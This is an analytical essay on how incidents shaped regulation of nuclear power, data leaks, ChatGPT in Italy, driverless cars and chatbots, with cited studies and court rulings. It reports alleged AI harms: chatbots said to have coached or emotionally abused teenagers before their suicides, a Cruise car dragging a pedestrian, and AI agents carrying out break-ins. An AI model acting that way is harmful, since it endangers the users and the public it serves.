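On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members responded with a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed strengthening the main treaty on nuclear safety, but in 2015 the treaty's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

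The IAEA existed and the cause was clear each time, so neither explains the difference. Much of the radioactive material that Fukushima released drifted over the Pacific, so other countries suffered less than they had from Chernobyl. Governments also already had a duty to notify their neighbours. The obvious next step was binding safety standards or compulsory inspections, which would have required governments to give up far more control over their own plants. The comparison suggests that governments can quickly agree to share information after a serious accident, but that agreeing to limit the technology itself is much harder.

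Germany, acting alone, went much further. It shut almost half of its reactors within months and set a 2022 deadline for the rest. The German economy ministry's statement *Ministers Lemke and Habeck* (BMWK, 2021) describes a broad consensus in 2011 that reversed an extension of the reactors' lives granted a year earlier. It defends the exit partly on the ground that closing the reactors had prevented enough radioactive waste to fill about 500 storage casks.

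The speed of Germany's decision is less surprising given the country's history. Germany had had a strong anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, and opposition to nuclear power was one of the founding causes of the Green party. A 2002 law had already provided for a gradual phase-out, which Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had weakened in 2010. Although Fukushima injured no Germans, much of the public had wanted a phase-out for years, and Merkel could largely return to the plan her opponents had written.

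Germany went ahead with its nuclear exit even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut gas supplies. The government kept the last three reactors open for a few extra months, then closed them in April 2023. By then, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59 percent of Germans thought the closure was wrong, whereas 81 percent had supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Sweden held a referendum after Three Mile Island, and its parliament resolved to close all reactors by 2010, but in that year most were still running and parliament voted to allow replacements. A distant deadline gives politicians time to change their minds before reactors close, after which reopening them is difficult.

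### Deaths from closing reactors

Germany's nuclear phase-out had victims too, although nobody can identify them individually. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that it cost the country €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

*Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains how economists estimated the effects of Germany's reactor closures. They gathered data on German power plants from 2010 to 2019 and trained a machine-learning model to predict each plant's hourly output, taking account of demand, fuel prices, renewable output and transmission limits. They ran the model once with the closures and once with the reactors still operating, and compared the results. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables.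 They then estimated how the extra pollution had affected people's health.

A 2020 version of the study put the cost higher, at roughly $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) reported that more than 70 percent of that came from 1,100 extra deaths a year. These figures imply that the economists valued each life at about $7.6 million or more, a contestable choice that heavily affects the dollar total. The estimate of deaths depends instead on the model of what would have happened without the closures.

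Mark Delucchi, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that the study focused too narrowly on a fairly obvious question. Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* also points out that new renewable sources generated more than enough electricity between 2011 and 2017 to replace the lost nuclear output. The economists answer that the same renewables could have replaced coal instead. They estimate that Germany would have burned a third less coal and a quarter less gas for electricity if it had kept the reactors while still expanding renewables. Their answer is convincing, although even while leaving nuclear power, Germany could have avoided many of the deaths by closing coal plants faster.

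Other estimates vary widely. WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, puts total premature deaths at 24,000 in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2025). The engineer Jan Emblemsvåg calculated that Germany would have saved about €600 billion by keeping its reactors, but the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI judged his analysis scientifically untenable in its *Critical response to the scientific article*. The study by Jarvis and colleagues is better evidence than either estimate because it models how individual plants would have operated.

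Germany's nuclear phase-out was meant to prevent an accident that had not happened, so it would be unfair to judge it by comparing deaths from coal with the deaths that German reactors had caused. Jarvis and colleagues address this by arguing that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the phase-out to look worthwhile.

As a rough calculation, suppose a major accident in Germany would cost €200 billion. At €3 billion a year, the phase-out would pay for itself only if it prevented such an accident every 67 years, and at €8 billion a year, every 25 years. The world's reactors had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima in about 14,500 reactor-years up to 2011. At that rate, Germany's 17 reactors would have one roughly every 430 years, so the phase-out appears to cost more than it saves on these assumptions. But if an accident would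 cost €1 trillion, preventing one every 333 years would justify spending €3 billion a year. The result therefore depends on how bad the worst case could be, and people disagree about the same question when they argue for restricting AI on catastrophic grounds.

Japan's reactors also stopped after Fukushima, as they closed for routine inspections and were not allowed to restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two operated for about a year from that summer, and a more lasting series of restarts began in 2015. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied a different way the shutdowns could kill people. Power companies bought more fossil fuel and raised their prices, so households used less electricity to heat their homes, and more people died in very cold weather.

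Prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions and less in others, partly because some regions had depended more on nuclear power. The economists used this variation to estimate how prices affected electricity use, and how the change in use affected deaths at different temperatures. In a 2019 version of the paper, they attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the price increases. That figure covered 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national total would be about 4,500 if people elsewhere responded the same way. By comparison, the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, and local authorities have linked more than 2,000 to the evacuation and its aftermath.

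These figures are uncertain because the government was also urging people to save electricity, and the effect of those appeals is hard to separate from the effect of prices. Heating subsidies could have prevented some of the deaths without restarting any reactors. However, Neidell and colleagues measured deaths from cold but not from the additional air pollution, so their estimate leaves out another likely harm from the shutdown.

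### Reform and over-restriction

Nuclear power offers good evidence to both supporters and critics of stronger AI rules. Supporters can point to Three Mile Island, where an accident that injured nobody led to better training, closer inspection and a lasting industry watchdog, which made American reactors safer to run. Critics cite the shutdowns in Germany and Japan, where fear of nuclear power exposed people to other dangers by removing a source of electricity that had been displacing coal and gas.

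Deschenes suggests that the German policy stayed popular for so long because a nuclear accident is easy to picture, particularly for people who remember Chernobyl, while a doctor cannot tell which power plant caused a patient's lung disease. Drug regulation has the same imbalance between visible and hidden victims. Public anger at present harm can therefore produce a rule, but it is a poor guide to how strict the rule should be.

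Researchers disagree about how far the lessons of nuclear history apply to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons, most of which cover weapons and international security as well as power plants. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and involves many private developers. Hatz replies that these differences can make the comparison useful, because they show which policies are unlikely to transfer.

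The cause of an AI accident may be harder to identify than the cause of a nuclear one. Investigators could identify the valve that stuck at Three Mile Island and the reactor that contaminated Sweden. The Option Space argues that if an AI system contributed to a financial crash or a power failure, investigators might have to decide whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or somebody who misused it. The nuclear reforms also depended on control of a small number of large, licensed sites. The NRC could put inspectors at every American reactor, and Germany could end nuclear generation by closing 17 reactors.

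## Data leaks: from breach laws to Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Lawmakers had been responding to leaks of personal data for two decades before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so regulators already had laws to apply when AI companies began to leak data too. Those laws mostly require companies to report a leak and sometimes to pay for it, but seldom to stop offering a product.

### Breach-notification laws

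In April 2002 intruders got into a payroll database covering about 265,000 California state employees, and the state took weeks to tell the employees. That September California enacted the first American law requiring businesses and state agencies to notify people whose unencrypted personal data had leaked.

ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, sold personal records to criminals who posed as legitimate businesses. In February 2005 it sent warning letters to about 35,000 people, all Californians, because only California required such warnings. Attorneys general in other states protested, and ChoicePoint wrote to about 110,000 more people. Federal investigators found at least 800 cases of identity theft, and the company paid $15 million in penalties and compensation. More than twenty states passed notification laws that year, many of them modelled on California's. In 2018 Alabama became the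 last of the fifty states to pass one.

This is a clear case of present harm leading to lasting rules, and other states could copy California's tested law. It also shows that a law can reveal harm. Without California's law, ChoicePoint might have told nobody, and other states would have had no scandal to respond to. The rules were modest, since a company could keep collecting and selling data as long as it disclosed leaks. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that the notification laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent.

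A far larger leak in 2017 changed less. Hackers took names, birth dates and Social Security numbers belonging to about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit bureau that had failed to install a security update. Most of the victims had never chosen to deal with the company. Equifax's chief executive left, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities. A 2018 law, mainly about loosening banking rules, required credit bureaus to let people freeze their files for free, but Congress passed no general privacy law.

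Members of Congress disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. A House committee approved a privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but the full House never voted on it. A similar dispute over state law held up the oil-spill bill until the Exxon Valdez ran aground. The Equifax breach did not end the deadlock over privacy, perhaps because it caused so little visible harm. American prosecutors blamed members of the Chinese military for the theft, and no known wave of fraud followed.

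### Cambridge Analytica and the law that came first

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that Italy later used against ChatGPT, predates the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which people often credit with bringing it about. The European Commission proposed the regulation in January 2012, and the EU adopted it in April 2016. The scandal broke in March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million, most of whom had never installed the quiz app that collected the data. People probably link the two because the regulation took effect in May 2018. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance are more likely to have helped the regulation, since they came while the European Parliament was considering the draft.

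The scandal did make a difference in California. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had been preparing a ballot measure on privacy since 2017, and technology companies were funding a campaign against it. Facebook stopped supporting that campaign in April 2018. Mactaggart collected more than 600,000 signatures, then agreed to drop the measure if legislators passed a similar law by 28 June, the deadline for withdrawing it. They passed one unanimously that day. Companies disliked the bill but preferred it to a ballot measure, which would have been much harder for legislators to amend.

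The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people see and delete the data companies hold on them and refuse its sale. Its text mentions Cambridge Analytica, but Mactaggart's measure might well have reached the ballot without the scandal, which did more to weaken his opponents than to inspire the measure. Voters strengthened the law in 2020.

### A caching bug and an urgent order

On 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI traced the fault to open-source software that its servers used to fetch stored user information. The software reused a pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection and could go to the next user. This usually caused an error, but the system accepted the stray data when it was of the right type. A change OpenAI had made at 1 a.m. caused a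 spike in cancelled requests.

The same bug may have exposed payment information for 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. Other users could have seen these subscribers' names, addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of their card numbers. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and notified the people affected. The leak was tiny compared with Equifax's. California's notification law would probably not have required OpenAI to notify anyone, because it covers items such as full card numbers and passwords, but not chat titles.

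Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, learned of the bug from the press. On 30 March its president signed an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The GDPR already gave the authority this power, so nobody had to wait for a new law. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority's later decision on the case, gives four grounds for concern:

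- OpenAI had not properly told users, or other people whose data it had collected, what it did with the data.
- It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

The leak prompted the inquiry, but all four grounds for the suspension concerned how OpenAI had built and launched ChatGPT. Eight weeks earlier, without a leak to prompt it, the Garante had issued a similar order against the companion chatbot Replika over risks to children and vulnerable users. The thalidomide disaster had likewise helped to pass a law that mostly dealt with older complaints.

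On 11 April the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. By the end of the month the company had to publish a clear notice, ask users their age and let people object to the use of their data in training. It also had to correct false statements about people or, where that was technically impossible, delete their data. It had longer to introduce a system for verifying ages and run an information campaign in the Italian media. None of the conditions concerned the security flaw. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after about four weeks.

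The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days of the suspension, then recovered. Some Italians did not wait for the suspension to end, and use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the suspension with real changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used, and argues that OpenAI would not have made them voluntarily. That may overstate the effect. OpenAI told the Garante that it had begun documenting its legal basis for training in January 2023 and was already setting up an Irish subsidiary at the time of the leak. But it introduced an age check and new ways to object within a month of the order, and is very unlikely to have moved so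 fast without it. OpenAI did not have to withdraw or retrain a model.

### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, equal to about 1.6 percent of its 2023 revenue. Of this, €9 million was for the failings on legal basis, transparency and age checks, and only €320,000 was for failing to report the leak to the Italian authority. The Garante rated the reporting violation as minor because the bug had potentially exposed 440 people in Italy, where ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users. OpenAI had reported the leak to the Irish regulator within three days, but Ireland had no jurisdiction over the company at the time.

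The remaining €5.68 million of the fine, almost eighteen times the amount for failing to report the leak, was for the information campaign about people's rights. The order required OpenAI to agree the contents with the authority, but it gave a newspaper interview, placed notices in two papers and put up a web page without doing so.

OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. The court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in an EU country answers to that country's regulator in cross-border matters. OpenAI had no such base when ChatGPT leaked data. The Irish regulator recognised its Dublin subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, nine months before the fine.

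The Garante had sent the continuing violations to Ireland but argued that it could still punish those that were already over. The judge disagreed, holding in Tribunale di Roma (2026) that jurisdiction depends on whether a regulator has reached a final decision before the company's EU base is recognised. If it depended on whether a violation was finished, the court reasoned, a judge would have to examine the violation before deciding which regulator had jurisdiction over it. The court did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so it never ruled on whether the company had broken the law.

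Lawyers disagree about whether the Irish regulator can now take over the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects it to do so. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that it can, because its authority comes from OpenAI's Irish base and the disputed conduct ended before that base existed. They warn that other companies could launch in Europe without a base, then open one before any regulator decides. Their worry is justified because the court did not explain how Ireland could punish the earlier conduct, though this is the ruling of a single judge. PPC Land, a trade publication, noted in June 2026 that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court.

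PPC Land reports that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, nearly 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that European regulators have announced since 2018. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine, although it largely agreed that the company had broken the rules. As of March 2026, no other European regulator had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

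### DeepSeek and pauses in training

The Garante acted even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular in January 2025. It asked what personal data DeepSeek collected and where the company stored them. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority barred them from processing Italians' data. That week the security firm Wiz reported finding a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. The Italian order was based on DeepSeek's replies rather than on that leak.

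The Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026, more than a year later. ChatGPT was back in four weeks because OpenAI negotiated. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025 and allowed them again in April, after the company revised its privacy policy. In these cases, the length of a suspension depended more on whether the company cooperated than on how much harm it had done.

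European privacy regulators have also restricted the training of AI models, which is closer to what advocates of slowing AI development want. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. That August the regulator went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Neither restriction followed a leak, and both limited the data a company could use without limiting how capable its models could be.

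### Employers ban chatbots, then buy them

Companies worried about their own secrets imposed some of the quickest restrictions, because they could see what they stood to lose and didn't need anyone's permission to act. In spring 2023 Samsung found that engineers had pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and in May it banned such tools on company devices. Apple restricted them the same month, and several large banks had already done so as a precaution.

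Companies' bans on chatbots were use restrictions, and many ended once AI companies sold versions suited to business. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 and promised not to train on customers' data. JPMorgan, one of the banks that had restricted ChatGPT, gave tens of thousands of employees an assistant built on OpenAI's models in 2024. The threat of losing business customers led AI companies to change what they offered, but those changes also helped the technology spread.

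### The leaks of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 security researchers got into McHire, a system with an AI chatbot that screens McDonald's job applicants, by using "123456" as both username and password. They could have accessed up to 64 million records. The supplier fixed the flaw within a day. In late July journalists found thousands of ChatGPT conversations that had appeared in Google's search results because users had ticked a box that made shared chats discoverable. OpenAI promptly removed the option.

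The next month, thieves stole access credentials from Drift, an AI chat tool for companies' websites, and used them to copy data from more than 700 organisations. This time the response was stronger. Within weeks, and without any order from a regulator, Salesforce, whose systems held much of the data, cut Drift off, and Drift's owner took it offline.

In October 2026 researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found 17.6 million exposed files belonging to 302.ai, a platform that offers access to many AI models. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), though nobody had confirmed that criminals had taken them. The following month, Ganglani's *Lovable AI Data Leak* (2026) reported that researchers had examined 159,041 apps built with Lovable, a tool for creating software without writing code. About 4,000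 of the apps, or 2.5 percent, were exposing data such as passport scans and private messages. So far there is little public sign that either discovery led to a restriction.

Some chatbot companies pass on users' conversations without a break-in or accident. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites of 42 chatbots, including ones for health and legal questions, by recording what the browser sent after each user action. Of these, 21 sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent users' exact words. Many also sent email addresses, which could link a conversation to a named person. Breach-notification laws are a poor fit for this sharing because the website is working as its owner set it up. The sharing may expose more people than the ChatGPT bug did, but it didn't happen on a single day and none of the victims has noticed it.

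### Why the restrictions are mild

Most of these leaks came from ordinary mistakes, such as a weak password or an open database, which the company could fix quickly. After that, there was little reason to keep the service closed. Similarly, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, an April 2023 statement on Italy's suspension, explained that the service could return once OpenAI complied, because the urgency behind the order would be gone. A national regulator's urgent measures can last no more than three months anyway if the company's EU base is in another country.

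The victims are also hard to mobilise. A person whose identity is stolen can rarely tell which leak was responsible, and most people whose data is leaked never notice a loss. Notifying victims and fining the company seem proportionate to that harm, whereas closing a popular service would inconvenience far more people than the leak had hurt. The GDPR allows regulators to permanently ban a company from processing data, but they have usually preferred to negotiate.

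Leaks are also weak evidence of how dangerous AI models are. The fault that exposed ChatGPT users' data could have occurred on a shopping site, and a less capable model would have leaked just as much. The break-ins that AI agents carried out in 2026, by contrast, depended on the models' capabilities. A leak is a good reason to demand better security, but not obviously a reason to limit the training of larger models.

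A leak of chat logs could change the politics of data leaks, because people tell chatbots things they would never tell a shop. If names were attached to millions of intimate conversations, the harm would be far easier to see than the harm from a stolen card number. But the nearest precedent suggests that a crackdown might not follow. In 2015 hackers published the details of more than 30 million accounts on Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, and news outlets linked several suicides to the leak. The company paid about $1.6 million to settle with American regulators and promised better security, and the site stayed open.

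## Driverless cars: permits withdrawn after road incidents

Officials have restricted driverless cars much faster than Congress restricted oil tankers or medicines. In the three best-known American cases, the orders came 8, 22 and 6 days after the incidents. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued two of those orders. It can suspend a company's permit at once if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public.

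California legislators created the permit system in 2012, years before a driverless car killed anyone. Google supported the bill because it wanted clear legal permission to test. A company now needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third, called a deployment permit, to offer its cars to the public. Like a drug maker, it must satisfy the regulator before releasing its product. California later used its power over permits in response to harm.

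### Uber in Arizona

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without a test permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel. California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then sent its cars to Arizona, which appealed to the company partly because it had no comparable permit system. Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them.

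On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object, and it discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up too late. The board named the driver's inattention as the main cause, but it also faulted Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight.

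Uber stopped its tests across North America straight away. Eight days after the death, Ducey told the state's transportation department to suspend Uber's testing. He had opened Arizona's roads to such tests by executive order, and he did not need the legislature's consent to remove one company. His order was as quick as California's later ones, so a state can suspend testing quickly without a permit system. The suspension depended little on Uber's candour, since the police had released the car's video within days and Ducey cited it in his letter. But Arizona had asked Uber for very little information before the crash, and the safety board recommended that the state start requiring companies to apply for permission and explain how they would manage the risks.

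Uber closed its Arizona operation in May 2018, resumed limited tests in Pittsburgh that December, and sold its self-driving business two years later. Other companies kept testing in Arizona, and Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

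The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four regulations. One allows the department to act if a company's vehicles are unsafe for the public, and another if the company has misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

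The misrepresentation charge concerned a video that Cruise showed DMV officials the day after the crash. According to the DMV, the footage ended when the car first stopped. The department heard about the dragging from another agency and received the full recording on 13 October, eleven days before the suspension. Cruise said it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. A law firm hired by Cruise to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise eventually admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

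San Francisco officials had already been trying to slow the industry down. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, to impose safety requirements before allowing an expansion. The commission allowed the expansion that August anyway. The DMV could respond to the crash on its own, without anyone first settling that dispute.

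Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. This probably overstates the crashes' effect, since Uber's programme continued for more than two years after its crash, and General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expansion. Still, Cruise had lost its main market for over a year, which must have made an expensive business harder to justify.

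### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following May, its cars drove into freeway construction zones. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger whose car sped up among the construction trucks while police chased it. Waymo suspended freeway rides without waiting for an order. Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company filed a federal recall report in June describing more than a dozen such incursions, and resumed the rides later in the year.

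On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that the Route 101 incident had involved no injuries or collisions.

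The department added a restriction to Waymo's permits that let the cars keep running on city streets. Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the California DMV has no authority. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, and the department has set no timetable.

Honesty with regulators may help explain why Waymo kept most of its service while Cruise lost all of its driverless operations. The DMV did not publicly accuse Waymo of hiding anything. It complained that the problem had come back, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the November incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. But the Cruise car had also seriously injured someone, so the two cases cannot show how much honesty affected the outcomes.

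Injury alone did not determine the response either. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators opened inquiries, but Waymo's service continued. The construction-zone incidents hurt nobody but led to a ban, apparently because they kept happening.

### What the 82 percent figure compares

Waymo's average record makes it seem a strange company to restrict. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevented 841 injury-causing crashes over about 270 million miles. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) contrasts the company's figure of 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers with California's finding of an imminent hazard.

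Waymo has explained the calculation using data through March 2026, when the total was 220.6 million miles. It counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, and divides by the miles its cars drove without a human driver, which gives 0.71 injury crashes per million miles. For human drivers, it starts with crashes that police recorded in the same areas and adjusts for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common on busy streets. The adjusted human rate is 3.91 per million miles, so Waymo's is 82 percent lower.

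The adjustments affect the size of Waymo's advantage, but the advantage remains without them. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human crash rate would be about 2.66 per million miles and Waymo's advantage about 73 percent.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Until June 2025, federal rules made companies report even trivial contact between a driverless car and another object, whereas human drivers often don't report real crashes. Waymo adjusts for this by raising the figure for human crashes. The IIHS researchers instead read the reports of 736 crashes and kept only the roughly 22 percent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

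That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a margin of error from about 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of crashes that caused injury was 81 percent lower. Its overall crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

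The researchers also give reasons for caution. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a driverless car can do better than average and still drive worse than a careful person. Deaths are too rare to compare with confidence. By the study's figures, human drivers in these cities were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so going 50 million miles without one is only weak evidence that driverless cars are safer.

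Both comparisons leave out freeways, which is a more important limit for the California dispute. Waymo's driverless cars did not drive on them during the IIHS study period, and Waymo's own method covers only surface streets. The cars' good record in cities therefore cannot show that they are safe at freeway speed near a construction crew.

### Does acting on incidents cost lives?

Jonathan Adkins leads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road-safety offices. In July 2026, before the freeway ban, Smart Cities Dive quoted him saying that regulators should judge driverless cars on millions of miles of data, not "overreactions caused by a single viral video". In the GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complained that people expect these cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

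Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. If a regulator had shut down the whole service for four weeks and average human drivers had covered the same distance, a rough calculation from the rates Waymo reports gives about 50 more injury crashes, three of them serious. The actual increase would probably be smaller, since nobody needs to replace the miles that Waymo's cars drive empty, and some passengers would take a bus or train.

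A restriction could do much more harm if it delays the technology for years. Using a model, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found in 2017 that allowing driverless cars once they were slightly safer than human drivers would usually save more lives than waiting for them to become nearly perfect. Nobody could identify the people whom an earlier introduction would have saved, as with the drugs that companies never developed after 1962.

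The objection is therefore strong against a long, general ban but much weaker against the November order, under which Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets, where its record is good. A single incident can also be stronger evidence of a wider problem with driverless cars than with human drivers, because Waymo's cars share software. Three of them entered the same construction-zone closure. An average over past miles may not yet include the worst result of such a fault, particularly if the company has only recently begun using freeways.

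Regulators would find it harder to justify keeping the freeways closed after Waymo had fixed the fault, or closing city streets because of it.

### What companies and the public get from permits

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, published in April 2026, announced stricter safety criteria for permits, broader data reporting and new enforcement tools. The rules also authorized driverless trucks. The department's director, Steve Gordon, said the changes would support the industry's growth.

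California's experience since 2023 is consistent with this. The state removed Cruise and let Waymo expand. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month there, according to the California Assembly. Passengers may have trusted Waymo more because they knew the state could remove an unsafe company, or they may just have liked the service. The trip figures are consistent with either explanation.

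The evidence that regulation produces information is stronger. Companies that test in California must report their mileage and each time a safety driver takes over, and the state has required crash reports since 2014. Federal regulators added a national reporting rule in 2021. Without these reports, Teoh and colleagues could not have produced the independent evidence that Waymo's defenders now cite.

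No national rule requires companies to report how far their driverless cars travel, and Waymo publishes its mileage by choice. The IIHS researchers had 141 Cruise crashes in their sample but not enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, so they could not tell whether Cruise's cars had been safer than human drivers before California took them off the road. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the present system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

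## Chatbot deaths and sexual deepfakes

California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road because the company needed the state's permission to run them. Nobody needs a permit to offer a chatbot or an image generator. Legislators therefore led much of the response when young people died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, and when people used AI to make sexual pictures of women and girls without their consent. The public knew the names of victims in both cases, and some victims and bereaved parents campaigned for new laws.

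### Two deaths and the lawsuits that followed

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* reports that she described his relationship with a chatbot as emotionally and sexually abusive. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death.

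No court has found that a chatbot caused either death. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no jury will weigh the evidence in those cases. OpenAI denies causing Adam Raine's death. It told the court that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

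A San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). A motion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths across the cases. Three of the five people who died were adults, the oldest aged 48, but most of the laws that followed protect only minors.

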